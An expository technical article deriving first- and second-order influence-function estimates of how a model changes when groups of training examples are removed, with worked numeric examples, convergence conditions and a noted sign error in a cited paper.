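# Second-order influence functions: predicting how a model changes when training data are removed

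## The question and the classical estimate

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a trained model would differ if certain examples had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without those examples gives the true answer, but it requires a full training run for each set of examples removed. Statisticians developed the first influence functions in the 1970s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to a wide audience in machine learning, and researchers now apply it to language models.

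The classical formula assumes that the model changes linearly as the weight on the removed data is reduced to zero. This is often accurate enough for removing one example among many thousands. Removing a whole group can change the model so much that the linear estimate becomes inaccurate, so second-order influence functions add terms that the linear estimate omits.

*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) lists practical uses for predicting the effect of removing training data, including cross-validation, putting a value on data, and machine unlearning, which means erasing the effect of particular data from a trained model. Many of these uses concern groups of training examples. For example, a hospital may want to know how one batch of measurements affected its model, or a company may want to divide credit among the people who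 labelled its data.

### The retraining effect

A model has parameters, a list of adjustable numbers written θ. In a simple spam filter each parameter might be the weight that the filter gives to one word. Each training example i, here an email with its correct label, has a loss ℓ_i(θ), which is large when the model does badly on that example. Training means finding the θ that makes the summed loss over all n examples as small as possible:

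L(θ) = ℓ_1(θ) + ℓ_2(θ) + … + ℓ_n(θ)

We write θ₀ for the trained parameters. L usually includes a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters, which stays in place when we remove training examples.

The gradient of an example's loss, g_i, is the list of its first derivatives at θ₀, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. At the minimum, the gradient of L is zero because the individual g_i, which are generally not zero, cancel. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ₀. It measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient of L changes as the parameters move away from the minimum.

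The removed set T contains k examples, a fraction p = k/n of the data. Retraining on the rest gives new parameters θ_T, and the retraining effect is the true change, θ_T − θ₀. Often we care instead about the loss f on a chosen example, such as a test email that the filter got wrong, and the retraining effect is then f(θ_T) − f(θ₀). The procedure is called leave-one-out retraining when k = 1 and leave-group-out retraining when k is larger.

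For a training set of 55,000 examples, testing the removal of each example on its own takes 55,000 retrainings, and testing every pair takes about 1.5 billion. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that even one retraining per example is infeasible for large language models.

### Deriving the estimate

The derivation turns a yes-or-no question (is the example in the training set?) into a continuous one by giving each example a weight. Ordinary training gives every example weight 1. Removal gives the members of T weight 0. In between, let each member of T have weight 1 − t, and let θ(t) be the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss

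L(θ) − t Σ_T ℓ_i(θ)

where Σ_T means the sum over the removed examples. As t runs from 0 to 1, θ(t) traces a path from the trained parameters θ₀ to the retrained parameters θ_T.

Every point on this path is a minimum, so the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero all the way along:

∇L(θ(t)) − t Σ_T ∇ℓ_i(θ(t)) = 0

Differentiate this condition with respect to t. The parameters depend on t, so the chain rule brings in second derivatives, and the result is

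[∇²L(θ(t)) − t Σ_T ∇²ℓ_i(θ(t))] θ′(t) = Σ_T ∇ℓ_i(θ(t))

At t = 0 the second term in the bracket vanishes and the first is H. The right-hand side is g_T, the sum of the removed examples' gradients at θ₀. So the path sets out with velocity θ′(0) = H⁻¹ g_T. The classical influence function takes this initial velocity as the whole change:

θ_T − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹ g_T

The gradients of all the examples sum to zero at θ₀, so the gradients left after removing T sum to −g_T. Going downhill on the remaining loss therefore means moving along g_T, adjusted for curvature by H⁻¹, which explains the formula's sign. The formula requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian. Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, one that curves upward in every direction and so has a single minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate these assumptions.

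The approximation is in the last step. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, describe it as removing an infinitesimal weight from each point and then extrapolating linearly to removing the full weight. But the true change is the integral of the velocity from t = 0 to t = 1, and the velocity can vary because both the bracket and the right-hand side change with t.

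A one-parameter model shows the gap between the classical estimate and the true change. The parameter θ is fitted to ten measurements with loss ½(θ − x_i)² each, so the minimum is their average. Suppose the average is 5 and two of the measurements equal 10. Each of those two has gradient 5 − 10 = −5, so their total gradient is g_T = −10. Every example contributes curvature 1, so H = 10, and the classical estimate of the change on removing both is −10/10 = −1. The true average of the other eight is 30/8 = 3.75, a change of −1.25. As the weight on the two measurements falls to zero, the speed at which the average moves rises from 1 to 1.56, because the total weight of the data is shrinking. Dividing −10 by 8, the curvature of the retained data only, gives exactly −1.25. This is the Newton step, (H − H_T)⁻¹ g_T, where H_T is the removed examples' part of the Hessian.

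How much the second-order term matters depends on the size of T. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) observe in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that for a single example the first-order term scales as 1/n and the second-order term as 1/n², so the second-order term is negligible in a large dataset. For a group of k examples the second-order term scales as k²/n², and it may not be small at p = 0.2 or 0.5.

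Papers use different conventions, so it is easy to get a sign or a factor of n wrong when moving a formula from one to another. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding a small weight ε to an example, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula. Their Hessian is the mean over examples, so each example has weight 1/n and removing it corresponds to ε = −1/n. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) applies the same ε to every member of a group. The minus signs and the factors of n cancel, which leaves H⁻¹ g_T with H a sum over examples. The sum is more convenient for removals because H_T can be subtracted directly from H.

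### The loss on a chosen example, and additivity

Getting from parameters to the loss f on a chosen example takes a second straight line. Near θ₀, a small move changes f by roughly its gradient times the move, so

f(θ_T) − f(θ₀) ≈ ∇f(θ₀) · H⁻¹ g_T

A positive value means that the loss on the chosen example would have been higher without T, so T was helping. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two linearisations separately, which is useful because each has its own error. In the example of the ten measurements, let f be the loss ½(θ − 2)² on a new measurement of 2. Its gradient at θ₀ is 3, so the estimated change in f is 3 × (−1) = −3. The true change is −2.97. The estimate is this close because two errors happen to offset each other. The first linearisation underestimates how far the parameter moves, and the second overestimates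 how much a given move lowers the loss. With a different test point, the errors could add up instead.

Both formulas are additive. The gradient g_T is a sum over the members of T, and the same H⁻¹ multiplies every term, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. This is the main reason people accept the classical estimate's errors. An analyst can compute and store one score per training example, then add scores to get the estimate for any group. Sorting the scores and taking the top k gives the k examples whose joint removal has the largest estimated effect on f. Rubinstein and Hopkins call additivity crucial for some applications and contrast the classical estimate with the Newton step, which needs a new inverse matrix for each group.

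The one exception is the self-loss, which Koh and colleagues also measure. It is the total loss on the removed examples themselves, so f changes with T and the estimate becomes g_T · H⁻¹ g_T. This contains a product for every pair of removed examples, so it is no longer a sum of one score per example.

The effects of actual retraining are not additive in general. Heo and colleagues stress that additivity comes from the first-order approximation. Removing one of the two 10s from the ten measurements lowers the average by 0.56, but removing both lowers it by 1.25, which is more than twice as much. This departure from additivity can be far larger in a model with many parameters. If only two emails in the training set contain a certain word, removing either one leaves the other to determine that word's weight, so neither looks important on its own. Removing both leaves the filter with no evidence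 about the word, an effect that the sum of their two small scores misses.

### Three meanings of "second-order"

The phrase "second-order" causes much confusion in this literature because it can refer to the derivatives of the training loss, to the change in the weights, or to the measured loss.

The classical influence function already uses second derivatives of the training loss, which are the entries of H. Some methods don't use them. The simplest of these that Sindlinger and colleagues compare replaces H with the identity matrix and scores training examples by how similar their gradients are to that of the test example. Koh and Liang describe their own formula as a single Newton step on a quadratic approximation to the loss, but it uses the curvature of the full data, with T still included. The formula remains first-order in the change of weights.

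An estimate can instead be second-order in the change of weights, meaning that it keeps the t² term in the expansion of θ(t), which describes how the velocity changes along the path. Basu and colleagues intend this sense, and it is what "second-order influence function" means for the parameters. Giordano, Jordan and Broderick (2019), in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, derive the same kind of series to any order by repeatedly differentiating the zero-gradient condition. Their terms differ slightly from those of Basu and colleagues, who raise the weights of the retained examples as they lower those of the removed ones, to keep the total weight fixed.

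Heo and colleagues keep the classical estimate of the parameter change, but include the curvature of the measured loss f when they calculate how that change affects f. A second-order correction can be applied to either the parameter change or the loss alone, but a complete second-order expansion of f in the weights needs both.

In semiparametric statistics, "higher-order influence functions" are a different tool, used to estimate quantities that depend on an unknown probability distribution, as in *Higher order Influence Functions and Minimax Estimation of Nonlinear Functionals* (Robins, Li and colleagues, 2016).

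### From robust statistics to machine learning

The idea predates its use in machine learning. Richard von Mises studied derivatives of statistics with respect to the data distribution in 1947. In 1972 Louis Jaeckel introduced the infinitesimal jackknife. The ordinary jackknife measures how variable an estimate is by recomputing it with each observation left out in turn. Jaeckel's version instead lowers each observation's weight by an infinitesimal amount, which requires only a derivative. Frank Hampel, a founder of robust statistics (the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin), published the influence curve in 1974. It describes how a statistic responds to a small extra mass of data at a point x. As *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2021) recounts, these tools were developed for different reasons but are identical.

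Regression analysts wanted a more practical tool, one that would spot the data points a fitted line depends on too much. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed a measure of each point's contribution to a least-squares fit, and Cook and Weisberg (1982) covered the subject at book length in *Residuals and Influence in Regression*. Their datasets were tiny by present standards, so computing the matrix inverse was no obstacle. One example from 1980 had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

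Forming and inverting the Hessian H is impractical for a model with millions of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided forming H by using only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. To test the formula against actual retraining, they trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and picked a test image that the model misclassified. They removed the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in test loss matched closely. They also tried a small convolutional network that had not finished training and whose Hessian was not positive definite. After damping H, which means adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to make it safe to invert, they found a correlation of 0.86 between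 predicted and actual changes over the 100 most influential images.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace a model's errors to its training data. They deleted 20 of the 24 children from a hospital dataset, and three of the remaining four had been readmitted after discharge. A model trained on the altered data wrongly classified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the learned parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. It was clearer from the influence scores. For one misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

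The retraining comparisons in that paper all removed one example at a time. How to estimate the effect of a larger change, such as that of a whole subpopulation of patients on a model, was left as "an open question" in the closing discussion. Two years later, Koh and colleagues tested the classical estimate on groups of up to a quarter of the training data. It ranked the groups well, but its predictions of the size of the effect were often badly wrong and usually too small.

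## Deriving the second-order correction to the parameters

The classical estimate uses only the velocity with which the parameters set out, H⁻¹g_T. A second-order estimate also uses the acceleration at the start. The Taylor series of the path θ(t), evaluated at t = 1, is

θ_T − θ₀ = θ′(0) + ½θ″(0) + …

and the classical estimate is the first term alone. Getting the second term takes one more differentiation.

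### With the other examples' weights fixed

Write L_T for the summed loss of the removed examples. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition once gave

[∇²L(θ(t)) − t ∇²L_T(θ(t))] θ′(t) = ∇L_T(θ(t))

Now differentiate again and set t = 0. The bracket becomes H and multiplies θ″. The explicit t in front of ∇²L_T contributes −H_T θ′. The curvature of L also changes as the parameters move, which brings in third derivatives. On the right, the gradient of the removed examples changes at the rate H_T θ′. Together,

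H θ″(0) − H_T θ′(0) + L‴[θ′(0), θ′(0)] = H_T θ′(0)

Here L‴[v, v] is the vector that results from applying the array of third derivatives of L twice to a direction v. Write u for the classical estimate H⁻¹g_T, which equals θ′(0). Solving for θ″(0) and halving it gives the second-order estimate:

θ_T − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹g_T + H⁻¹H_T H⁻¹g_T − ½ H⁻¹L‴[u, u]

The matrix H_T enters the derivation twice, which cancels the ½ in the middle term. First, as the removed examples lose weight, they contribute less curvature, so the same gradient moves the parameters further. Second, as the parameters move away from the values that suit the removed examples, the gradients of those examples grow, so each further cut in their weight has a larger effect. In a convex model, both effects make the true change larger than the classical estimate, which fits the underestimates that Koh and colleagues found.

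The middle term can also be derived from the function that the classical estimate minimises, ½ δ·Hδ − g_T·δ, where δ is the parameter change. *Groups Don't Move as One* points out that the removed examples enter this function only through a linear term, so it omits the curvature that reweighting them takes away. Subtracting ½ δ·H_Tδ accounts for that curvature, and the minimum then satisfies Hδ = g_T + H_Tδ. Solving this equation exactly gives the Newton step. Substituting the classical estimate u for δ on the right-hand side and solving for the δ on the left gives u + H⁻¹H_T u, which is the second-order estimate without its third-derivative term.

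Suppose now that the ten measurements come from instruments of different precision. Each loss is ½h_i(θ − x_i)², where the curvature h_i is larger for a more precise instrument. Two precise measurements of −0.5 have curvature 2 each, and eight rougher measurements of 1/3 have curvature 0.75 each. The trained parameter is the weighted average, which is 0, and the total curvature is H = 10. Together, the two precise measurements have gradient g_T = 2 and curvature H_T = 4 at the trained parameter. Removing them moves the average to 1/3, so the retraining effect is 0.333. The classical estimate is g_T/H = 2/10 = 0.200. The correction is H_T/H = 4/10 of the classical estimate, or 0.080, so the second-order estimate is 0.280.

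The correction is a sum of terms H⁻¹H_i H⁻¹g_j, one for every ordered pair of removed examples, including each example paired with itself. The estimate for removing a group is therefore no longer the sum of the estimates for removing each example alone. The estimate is 0.120 for removing one of the two precise measurements and 0.280 for removing both. The 0.040 beyond twice 0.120 comes from the terms that pair each measurement with the other.

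An appendix to *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) rewrites these pairs to show which examples gain weight. It replaces H_T with the sum of the products g_i g_iᵀ, a common approximation when the loss is a negative log-probability. Constants aside, the correction then multiplies each removed example's classical contribution by 1 + g_i·u, so an example counts for more if its gradient aligns with the group's combined effect and for less if it opposes it. The approximation is only right on average over labels drawn from the model's predictions, and it can be poor for a group of examples whose true labels the model gives low probability. If a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.2, for example, the approximate curvature factor is 0.64, but the actual value is 0.16.

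### The third-derivative term

The last term, −½ H⁻¹L‴[u, u], corrects for any change in curvature between θ₀, where H was measured, and the new parameters. If every loss is quadratic in the parameters, as in least-squares regression, the curvature is the same everywhere and the term is zero.

The logistic regression loss is not quadratic, so its curvature changes as the parameters move. If the model gives an example probability σ of being positive, the example's curvature is proportional to σ(1 − σ) and its third derivative to σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). The ratio of the third derivative to the curvature is 1 − 2σ, so the curvature hardly changes at first when σ is near ½, but initially changes at a rate of nearly 100% per unit of log-odds when the model is confident. Whether the third-derivative term matters depends on how far the removal shifts the model's predictions.

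The third-derivative term is usually dropped, but it can be larger than the H_T term, as a spam filter with a single parameter shows. Let θ be the log-odds that an email is spam, regardless of its words, and suppose 20 of the 100 training emails are spam. Training gives θ₀ = ln(20/80). Removing 10 of the spam emails changes this to ln(10/80), so the retraining effect is −0.693. At θ₀, each spam email has gradient 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and every email has curvature 0.16, which gives g_T = −8, H = 16 and H_T = 1.6. The classical estimate is −0.5. The H_T term adds −0.05 and the third-derivative term adds −0.075, which brings the estimate to −0.625.

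The exact path in this model is ln(1 − t/2), whose series begins −t/2 − t²/8 − t³/24. The two corrections add up to the second term, which is −0.125 at t = 1. Adding higher-order terms while ignoring third and higher derivatives would not close the gap, because that series converges to the Newton step, −8/14.4 = −0.556, rather than to the exact value, −0.693.

Basu and colleagues write down the third-derivative term but drop it because they consider it small. They say their experiments with the cross-entropy loss, which logistic regression uses, indicate that this is approximately justified. The evidence is indirect because they measured the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining, and an error that shrinks all the estimates by the same factor would not change that correlation.

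### Keeping the total weight constant

On the path that Basu and colleagues use, the total weight of the data stays at n instead of shrinking to n − k. They argue that the weights should remain a valid distribution, and that this makes for a fair comparison with retraining. As the removed examples' weights fall from 1 to 0, those of the retained examples rise from 1 to 1/(1 − p). In terms of t, the reweighted loss is

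(1 + pt/(1 − p)) L(θ) − (t/(1 − p)) L_T(θ)

At t = 1 this is the loss on the retained data multiplied by 1/(1 − p). Multiplying a loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so both paths end at the same θ_T. The two estimates differ because the paths differ, and a low-order Taylor series is more accurate on the straighter path.

This equivalence assumes that any regulariser scales up by the same factor as the loss on the retained examples. Some training code averages the loss over the remaining examples but leaves the regulariser unchanged. Retraining then gives slightly different parameters, so the estimate needs to follow the training code's convention.

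The derivation is the same as before. The first derivative of the path is now θ′(0) = u/(1 − p), which is larger than the classical estimate. Leaving out third derivatives, the second-order term is

½θ″(0) = (1/(1 − p)) (H⁻¹H_T − pI) θ′(0)

where I is the identity matrix. Adding the two and collecting terms gives

θ_T − θ₀ ≈ [(1 − 2p)/(1 − p)²] H⁻¹g_T + [1/(1 − p)²] H⁻¹H_T H⁻¹g_T

For the ten measurements, p = 0.2. The first-order term is 0.200/0.8 = 0.250 and the correction is 0.0625, so the estimate is 0.3125. This is closer to the true value of 0.333 than the 0.280 from the fixed-weight version. The collected formula gives the same total as the sum of 0.1875 and 0.125. Its first coefficient falls to zero at p = ½ and is negative for larger groups, so when half the data are removed, the entire estimate comes from the term containing H_T.

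### A sign to check

Anyone who implements this estimate from the original paper should check one sign. Basu and colleagues write the parameter change as εθ⁽¹⁾ + ε²θ⁽²⁾, where ε is the increase in the group's weight. In the notation used here,

θ⁽¹⁾ = −u/(1 − p)

θ⁽²⁾ = (1/(1 − p)) (pI − H⁻¹H_T) θ⁽¹⁾

Removal corresponds to ε = −1, which reverses the sign of only the first-order term, so the estimate for removal is −θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾. Theorem 1 of the paper defines the second-order influence function as θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾, which is the series at ε = +1.

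The distinction between removal and upweighting is harmless in a first-order estimate, because the two effects differ only in sign. At second order, negating the sum in Theorem 1 doesn't work, because it gives −θ⁽¹⁾ − θ⁽²⁾, which subtracts the correction instead of adding it. For the ten measurements, this gives 0.250 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, which is worse than the classical estimate of 0.200.

The sum in Theorem 1 is a reasonable estimate of the parameter change at ε = +1, where the two precise measurements count double instead of being removed and the other eight have weight 0.75. Refitting with those weights changes the parameter by −0.200, and θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾ is −0.1875.

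Equation 17 of the same paper expands the removal series correctly, with the factors (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)² and 1/(1 − p)² derived above. Basu and colleagues repeat that expression in their appendix on efficient computation, so their experiments probably used the correct series. But the additive form also appears in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, which sets removal at ε = −1 and adds the first two terms. It then adds a third-order term with a minus sign that contradicts its own second-order step. For quadratic losses, each coefficient in the series is the previous one multiplied by the same matrix, (pI − H⁻¹H_T)/(1 − p), with no extra minus sign.

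Basu and colleagues introduce their second term as the second derivative of the parameters with respect to ε, but the formula they derive is the coefficient of ε², which is half that derivative. Computing the derivative by automatic differentiation will therefore give twice what the formula gives.

### How much of the change each estimate recovers

For a model with one parameter and quadratic losses, the accuracy of every version depends on just two numbers. One is p, the group's share of the examples. The other is its share of the curvature, r = H_T/H. Retraining gives g_T/(H − H_T), which equals u/(1 − r). The fixed-weight estimate is u(1 + r), so the fraction of the true change that it recovers is

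(1 + r)(1 − r) = 1 − r²

The version with constant total weight follows the same pattern, with r replaced by

s = (r − p)/(1 − p)

and it recovers 1 − s². The first-order estimates recover 1 − r and 1 − s. In the ten-measurement example r = 0.4 and s = 0.25.

| Estimate | Change in θ | Share of the retraining effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 0.333 | 100% |
| Classical | 0.200 | 60% |
| Second-order, other weights fixed | 0.280 | 84% |
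| First-order, total weight constant | 0.250 | 75% |
| Second-order, total weight constant | 0.3125 | 94% |
| Second-order, total weight constant, wrong sign | 0.1875 | 56% |

The number s measures how far the group's curvature is from typical. If a group makes up 20% of the data and 20% of the curvature, then s = 0 and the first-order estimate with constant total weight is exact. This was the case for the ten equally precise measurements in the earlier example, where the estimate −1/0.8 equals the true value, −1.25. Raising the other weights accounts for the smaller amount of data, so the second-order term only has to correct for the unusual part of the group's curvature. The fixed-weight correction has to account for both the smaller amount of data and the unusual curvature.

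Constant total weight is therefore usually the better choice, but it is more accurate only when r is greater than p/(2 − p), which is roughly half the group's share of the data. Below that, the fixed-weight version is more accurate. Some groups do have so little curvature. In logistic regression, for example, examples that the model classifies with near certainty have almost none.

When a model has many parameters, r becomes a set of values, the eigenvalues of H⁻¹H_T. Each eigenvalue is the group's share of the curvature in one direction of parameter space, and the formulas above hold in each of these directions separately. A group can supply little of the curvature overall but nearly all of it in one direction. For example, if only two emails contain a certain word, they supply nearly all the curvature for that word's weight. If they supply curvature 0.5 in that direction and the regulariser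 supplies 0.05, then r = 0.91. The classical estimate then recovers 9% of the change in the word's weight, and the second-order estimate recovers 17%. Holding the total weight constant makes almost no difference, because two emails are a tiny share of the data. The correction helps most when r is moderate, and r depends on the model as well as on the size of the group.

### When the series converges

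Adding further terms helps only if the series converges. For quadratic losses with fixed weights, each term is H⁻¹H_T times the one before, so the full series is

u + (H⁻¹H_T)u + (H⁻¹H_T)²u + …

The series converges to the retraining effect for any gradient of the removed examples, as long as every eigenvalue r of H⁻¹H_T lies strictly between −1 and 1. If no example has negative curvature and the retained data still determine all the parameters, every r is at least 0 and below 1, so the series always converges. Each extra term multiplies the error along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue r, so convergence can be slow when some r is close to 1. For the ten measurements, the successive estimates are 0.200, 0.280, 0.312 and 0.325.

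With constant total weight, the ratio between terms is s, which is below −1 whenever r is less than 2p − 1. In a convex model, this can happen only when the group is more than half the data and has little curvature. For example, if p = 0.6 and r = 0.1, the true change is 1.11u, but the first-order estimate is 2.5u and the second-order estimate is −0.625u, which has the wrong sign. The fixed-weight version recovers 99% of the change. A large random sample avoids this problem in a model with few parameters, since its share of the curvature will be close to its share of the data.

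A further limit is that when the loss is not quadratic, the retrained parameter may not exist. The series for the spam filter's path, ln(1 − t/2), converges at t = 1. But removing all 20 spam emails changes the path to ln(1 − t), which goes to minus infinity as t approaches 1. Every finite-order estimate is still finite, so the estimate alone can't show that there is no retrained parameter.

Negative curvature can break the series. At a minimum of the training loss, the total curvature H cannot be negative in any direction, but in a neural network the contributions of individual examples can be. Suppose the removed group has curvature −1.5 times the total in some direction. The retained data then have curvature 2.5H, and the Newton step is 0.4u. The series 1 − 1.5 + 2.25 − … diverges, and the second-order estimate is −0.5u, so the correction gives the wrong sign where the classical estimate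 had the right one. If instead the retained examples have negative curvature in that direction, then r is greater than 1. Removing the group turns a valley of the loss into a ridge, the parameters move to another region, and no local expansion can predict where they end up.

The path may also stop being smooth, because an invertible H guarantees a differentiable path only for small changes in weight, near t = 0. For example, a minimum can flatten and vanish partway along the path, and the model then settles in another one. Heo and colleagues note that in a non-convex model the minimiser need not be a smooth function of the weights, and they conclude that an expansion like that of Basu and colleagues is poorly conditioned.

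A common remedy replaces H with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the part of the curvature that comes from the loss as a function of the model's outputs and discards the part that can be negative. If we replace H_T in the same way, every r is at least 0 and below 1, so the series converges. The series then converges to the minimum of a convex quadratic substitute for the loss, which may not be close to the retrained network's parameters.

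### The higher-order infinitesimal jackknife

Giordano and colleagues prove error bounds for the expansion at every order. They give each example an arbitrary weight and expand the solution around the point where all weights are 1. Setting a weight to 0 removes that example. Random whole-number weights give the bootstrap, which measures an estimate's variability by refitting on samples drawn with replacement from the data. They show that for the bootstrap, a first-order expansion gives the same covariance as the standard normal approximation, so improving on that approximation requires at least a second-order expansion.

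Their recursion repeats the differentiation that gave the second-order term. Write θ_j for the j-th derivative of the fixed-weight path at t = 0. The first three steps are

H θ₁ = g_T

H θ₂ = 2H_T θ₁ − L‴[θ₁, θ₁]

H θ₃ = 3H_T θ₂ + 3L_T‴[θ₁, θ₁] − 3L‴[θ₁, θ₂] − L⁗[θ₁, θ₁, θ₁]

and the estimate of the change is θ₁ + θ₂/2 + θ₃/6 + … . The newest derivative always appears exactly once, multiplied by H, and everything on the right-hand side comes from lower orders. A single factorisation of H therefore serves every order and every group. For the spam filter the third line gives θ₃ = −0.25, and the estimate improves from −0.625 to −0.667.

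The recursion needs the arrays of higher derivatives only as applied to particular vectors, so the full arrays don't have to be stored. For the logistic regression with 7,840 parameters that Koh and Liang trained on MNIST, the array of third derivatives would have about 480 billion entries. Giordano and colleagues compute the products directly by forward-mode automatic differentiation, which follows the effect of a step in one chosen direction through the calculation. The products must be recomputed for each removed set.

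Their main theorem bounds the error of the order-j expansion by at most a constant times δ^(j+1), where δ bounds how much the reweighting changes the average gradient, Hessian and higher derivatives anywhere in a region around the path. The loss must have j + 2 continuous derivatives, all bounded in that region, and must be strongly convex there, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive level in every direction. The reweighting must also be small enough that the Hessian remains safely invertible along the whole path. Neural networks generally fail these conditions, and so does the filter when all the spam is removed from its training data.

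When one example is removed, δ shrinks as the dataset grows. If the data and parameters are bounded, the worst error over all n possible removals falls as 1/n² for the first-order estimate and 1/n³ for the second-order one. If the derivatives only have finite variance, the rates are 1/n and 1/n^1.5. When a fixed fraction p of the data is removed, δ is roughly proportional to p and does not shrink as n grows. The theorem still suggests an error of order p³ for the second-order estimate, compared with p² for the first-order one, but whether that is small depends on the constants, and Giordano and colleagues concede that their bounds scale poorly with the number of parameters.

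Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, derive higher-order estimates by expanding the loss on the retained data and minimising the expansion, instead of expanding the path of the minimum. In their method, "second-order" means a quadratic approximation to the loss, and minimising it gives the Newton step. For leave-one-out removal, they prove that this estimates cross-validation loss with an error of order 1/n². The classical estimate has the same error rate, so the theory does not show which is more accurate when a single example is removed.

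Their bounds separate the two sources of error in the classical estimate. The bound on the Newton step's error is proportional to how fast the Hessian can change, which is a limit on third derivatives, so it is zero for quadratic losses. The bound on the gap between the Newton step and the classical estimate contains no third derivatives and grows with the removed example's curvature. The two bounds correspond to the L‴ and H_T terms of the second-order estimate, respectively.

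The formulas of Basu and colleagues and of Giordano and colleagues differ both in the choice of path and in the third-derivative term, which Basu and colleagues drop. If there is no regulariser, giving the retained examples weight 1/(1 − p) in the jackknife reproduces the series of Basu and colleagues with that term restored. For the spam filter that loses half its spam, restoring the term moves the estimate from −0.556 to −0.648, while the actual effect of retraining is −0.693. Giordano and colleagues ran no experiments, so they did not measure how much the term contributes on real data.

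## From a change in parameters to a change in loss

Most questions about training data concern a model's predictions, not its parameters. Even with a perfect estimate of the parameter change, using the slope of a measured loss f at θ₀ can give a poor estimate of the change in f, because f is curved and its slope changes between θ₀ and θ_T.

Let δ be any estimate of the parameter change, and let ∇f and H_f be the gradient and Hessian of f at θ₀. To second order,

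f(θ₀ + δ) − f(θ₀) ≈ ∇f·δ + ½ δ·H_f δ

The linear formula keeps only the first term, which is enough for some measured quantities. For example, a linear model's raw prediction on a test example is a weighted sum of the parameters, so its H_f is zero. Koh and colleagues advise measuring a quantity with low curvature, such as this prediction, where possible.

### Where the error comes from

In the example of ten measurements of unequal precision, removing the two precise ones moves the parameter from 0 to 1/3. This raises the loss on those two by 0.889 and the loss on all ten by 0.556. The table gives estimates of both increases for each parameter estimate from the previous section.

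| Parameter change used | Removed examples' loss, linear | Removed examples' loss, quadratic | Full training loss, linear | Full training loss, quadratic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical, 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Second-order, other weights fixed, 0.280 | 0.560 | 0.717 | 0 | 0.392 |
| Second-order, total weight constant, 0.3125 | 0.625 | 0.820 | 0 | 0.488 |
| Retraining, 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.556 |

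Even with the true parameter change, the linear formula gives only 0.667 for the removed examples' loss. Koh and colleagues split the gap between the classical and Newton-step estimates into a part due to the error in the parameter change and a part due to the curvature of f. The Newton step is exact here, so the gap is the whole error of 0.489, of which 0.267 comes from the parameter change and 0.222 from the curvature. They also prove that in a convex model the classical estimate of the self-loss never exceeds the Newton-step estimate, apart from a term that depends on the third derivatives of f. This explains a downward bias that earlier researchers noticed when using influence functions to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation.

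The linear formula does worst on the full training loss. The gradient of this loss is zero at θ₀, so the linear estimate is zero whatever the parameter change. The quadratic term accounts for all of the effect, and it is sensitive to errors in δ because it scales with the square of δ's size. In this example, the classical estimate recovers 60% of the parameter change but only 36% of the rise in the loss.

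The average loss on held-out data can come close to this case. If a model generalises well, the parameters that minimise the training loss also nearly minimise the held-out loss, so the held-out gradient is small. A single test example usually has a much larger gradient, especially if the model misclassifies it, so the linear formula is more useful for single examples. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) studies models at a flat minimum of the validation loss, and adds the quadratic term when estimating the influence of single training examples.

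*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* corrects the parameters but uses a linear approximation of the measured loss, on the grounds that the parameter shift typically captures the dominant second-order effects. This is partly right for the removed examples' own loss. The H_T correction to the parameters adds u·H_T u to the estimate, where u is the classical parameter change, and the curvature of f adds half as much (0.16 and 0.08 in the example). The argument fails for a loss near its minimum, because correcting the parameters contributes almost nothing through the linear term.

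If f is convex, the quadratic term is never negative. Leaving it out makes predicted rises in the loss too small and predicted falls too large. This fits the test-loss results of Koh and colleagues, where the classical estimate was too small for groups whose removal raised the loss, but not for groups whose removal lowered it.

When the two errors offset each other, correcting only one makes the estimate worse. In the first section's example, the true change is −2.97 and the classical estimate is −3. Adding the quadratic term alone changes the estimate to −2.5, correcting the parameter change alone changes it to −3.75, and making both corrections gives the true value.

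### Pairs of examples

The classical parameter change is a sum of contributions u_i = H⁻¹g_i, one for each removed example. The quadratic term therefore splits into pairs:

½ u·H_f u = ½ Σ_i Σ_j u_i·H_f u_j

where i and j both run over the removed set. The terms with i = j belong to single examples. The others are interactions, and each pair of different examples appears twice, which cancels the ½.

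When f is convex, a positive pair term means that the two removals move the model's parameters in similar directions, with more weight given to directions in which f is more curved. Removing both examples then raises f by more than the sum of their separate effects. A negative term means that the two movements partly cancel.

For the full training loss in the ten-measurement example, each precise measurement has u_i = 0.1 and contributes 0.05 on its own. The pair term adds 0.10, so the estimate for removing both is 0.20, four times the estimate for removing one. Retraining gives 0.078 for one and 0.556 for both, about seven times as much. The pair term has the right sign but is too small, because removing both measurements changes the parameters by more than the sum of the two separate changes, and u leaves out that extra change.

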